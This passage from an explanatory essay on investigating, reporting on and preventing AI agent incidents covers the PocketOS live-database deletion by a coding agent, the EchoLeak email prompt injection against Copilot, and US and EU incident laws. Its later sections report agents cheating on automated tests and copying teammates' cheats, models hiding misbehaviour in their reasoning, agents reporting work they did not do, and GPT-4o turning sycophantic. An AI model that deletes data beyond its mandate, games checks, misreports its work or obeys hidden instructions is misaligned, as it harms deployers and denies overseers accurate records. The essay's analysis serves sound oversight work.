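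The damage also depends on what the deployer lets the agent do. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks, and 200 of them offer a harmful shortcut. A model that takes 8% of the shortcuts will take 16, and if one in ten of those does permanent damage, the organisation can expect 1.6 permanent losses. A much worse model that takes half the shortcuts will take 100, but if the deployer can undo nearly all the damage, so that only one in 100 is permanent, the organisation can expect one permanent loss. These numbers are invented, but they show why an organisation shouldn't rely on choosing a good model if it hasn't limited the agent's access.

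### How to investigate an agent incident

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that aviation and other industries use to trace an accident through a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
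- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear request, excessive access or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in noticing information, understanding it, choosing an action or carrying it out. The label doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

In the PocketOS case, one system factor was that Cursor's safeguards didn't block the command. The contextual factors included the token's broad permissions, the lack of a confirmation step and backups stored alongside the original data. The cognitive error, if the agent's own explanation is right, was assuming that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Cursor, Railway, PocketOS and Anthropic could each have prevented the loss by fixing a different problem. A database that recorded only one main cause would omit most of these factors.

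Incident databases built on press reports rarely contain the records investigators need to identify such causes. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what should go into an incident report from more sensitive material that developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Type of record | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's activity | Logs with private details removed | All inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times and identifiers |
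| The system | Exact model and version, and links to public documentation | Details of training, and a log of changes to the model and surrounding code |
| The tools | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | What it tried to do with each tool, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

A deployer could keep much of the first and third rows itself, but would need the developer's help with the second. The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers found in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices didn't explain how the defences had failed, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the fix was adequate or whether other products had the same weakness.

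Even in a complete log, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide its misbehaviour. Investigators should therefore give more weight to the commands an agent ran than to its explanations.

Developers may also delete the logs too soon. The paper reports that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing kept. Thirty days may be enough when an agent deletes a database, because the owner notices at once, but one of the faults in Australia's unemployment penalties lasted nearly four years before officials found it. A benefits agency would have to keep its AI agents' logs for at least as long as claimants can challenge a decision, and protect the private information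 in them.

### Who has to report

Three American states have passed laws on serious AI incidents, all aimed at developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues list the four events that it treats as a "critical safety incident":

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or their alteration or theft, leads to death or injury.
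- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The developer must report to California's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

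New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

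An agent that wrongly stopped someone's benefits would normally fall outside these definitions, because the agency using it is not a frontier developer and a lost payment is not legally a catastrophe. California's law limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even the roughly A$750 million that Robodebt wrongly took would not have met the financial threshold, and the deletions at PocketOS and TV4 would not count either. Illinois's auditors will examine developers, so they will have no particular reason to look at how an agency has set up its agents.

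The narrow scope is reasonable for laws meant to prevent rare disasters. If an emergency services office received a report of every wrongful denial, it would soon have the same backlog as hospitals with too many incident reports. But the narrow scope leaves the harms described in earlier sections to other rules, few of which require a deployer to tell anyone about a failure.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the provider and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is better than 30 days but much too short for a fault like the Australian one. New York City's Local Law 144 binds employers, and they could hardly claim an exemption because an agent rejected applicants by itself.

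Ordinary law also applies when an organisation uses an AI agent. A benefits agency must follow benefits law whether a person, a fixed rule or an agent stops a payment. A claimant can use that law to challenge the decision, but the law doesn't ensure that the next agency hears about the fault.

### Which measures carry over to agents

Stop conditions should work at least as well for agents as for older systems, provided that software enforces them. Amsterdam's officials had months to study their fraud model's results before they cancelled it, but nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds it took an agent to delete PocketOS's data. Written rules didn't prevent the deletion. A delay like Railway's gives people time to react without having to approve every step. A benefits agency could let an AI agent propose stopping a payment but make the payment system wait a month, during which the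 claimant can object.

The requirement for independent evidence also applies to agents, and they could make it easier to meet. HMRC dropped its early payroll check as too complicated for temporary staff, but an agent could look up the payroll record for every claimant. HMRC would have to confirm from the logs that the agent had done so, because an agent may report work it hasn't done. As with Detroit's lineups, the second check has to bring in new information. Asking another copy of the same model to approve the decision would add much less than checking payroll, since both copies could misread the same record in the same way.

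Outside audits apply less fully to agents. Gray Swan's work shows that outsiders can test a model, and they can repeat a test thousands of times with one detail changed. But a test of the model alone would not have found PocketOS's token. An auditor also has to examine the deployer's permissions, instructions and logs, and repeat the work when any of them changes or the developer releases a new model. A yearly certificate could be out of date within weeks. Random checks of recent decisions would suit agents better, especially if the deployer can't predict the timing of the checks.

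Liability may weaken because more companies are involved. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway and put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility, while Railway could point out that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file. In the incentive formula, these disputes lower d, the share of harms that an organisation pays for. Good logs would raise d by showing who controlled the step that failed. But, in line with McGregor's objection to liability, a company that fears being sued may keep as few logs as possible. Lawmakers could respond by making logs compulsory, or by letting courts assume that missing logs would have counted against a deployer that chose not to keep them.

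Near-miss reporting could improve most. Unlike a busy nurse, software can record every problem it encounters, including each command that a safeguard blocks. The same logs also record successful tasks, so an organisation could calculate a rate of near misses, as airlines do with accidents per departure. But the AI Incident Database's narrow definition of a near miss would exclude most blocked commands, and somebody still has to read the records. Railway's customer reported a deletion by an agent, and the report didn't prevent the next one.

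### Whether agents could repeat fewer harms

Agents may repeat fewer harms than people do, because a developer can correct a shared model for every user at once, whereas a police force has to train each new detective. Railway protected all its customers within days, while many hospitals kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after its replacement came out. Newer models can also behave better. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

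An agent system may also be able to turn its own failures into rules. *AIR* (2026) describes software that detects an incident, limits and repairs the damage, and then writes a rule to prevent the same incident in later runs. The researchers tested it on agents that write code, act in a physical environment or operate a computer, and checked by hand whether each new rule worked. They report robust results for the coding agents. This resembles what Levitt and March meant by building a lesson into a routine, except that the software applies the rule every time and staff turnover can't erase it.

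Replit and Railway fixed the systems around the model, but those fixes did nothing for customers of other companies. The models may also have kept a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently assumed that its command would affect only a test environment, and three months later Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. The new version had not eliminated this kind of error, though two cases are too few to show whether it was safer.

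Central updates can also spread a new fault to everyone. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, even OpenAI found the cause hard to identify, because each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. A developer also can't correct a fault in the deployer's policy. If an agency tells an AI agent to treat a missed flight as proof of emigration, a better model may only apply the mistake more reliably.

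Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six advanced models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

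Marking the cheat as rejected gave little protection, because most agents copied it anyway. Cheating also carried over to new problems. When shown an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

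These experiments concerned cheating on automated checks, so they don't show that an agent would repeat a wrongful benefit decision or a database deletion. But they suggest a risk in giving agents the kind of shared memory that McGregor wanted for companies. An agent may treat a recorded failure as an example to follow, whereas people usually understand that they should avoid it. An organisation would be safer keeping the full record for human investigators, giving its agents only the corrected procedure, and using software to block the harmful action.
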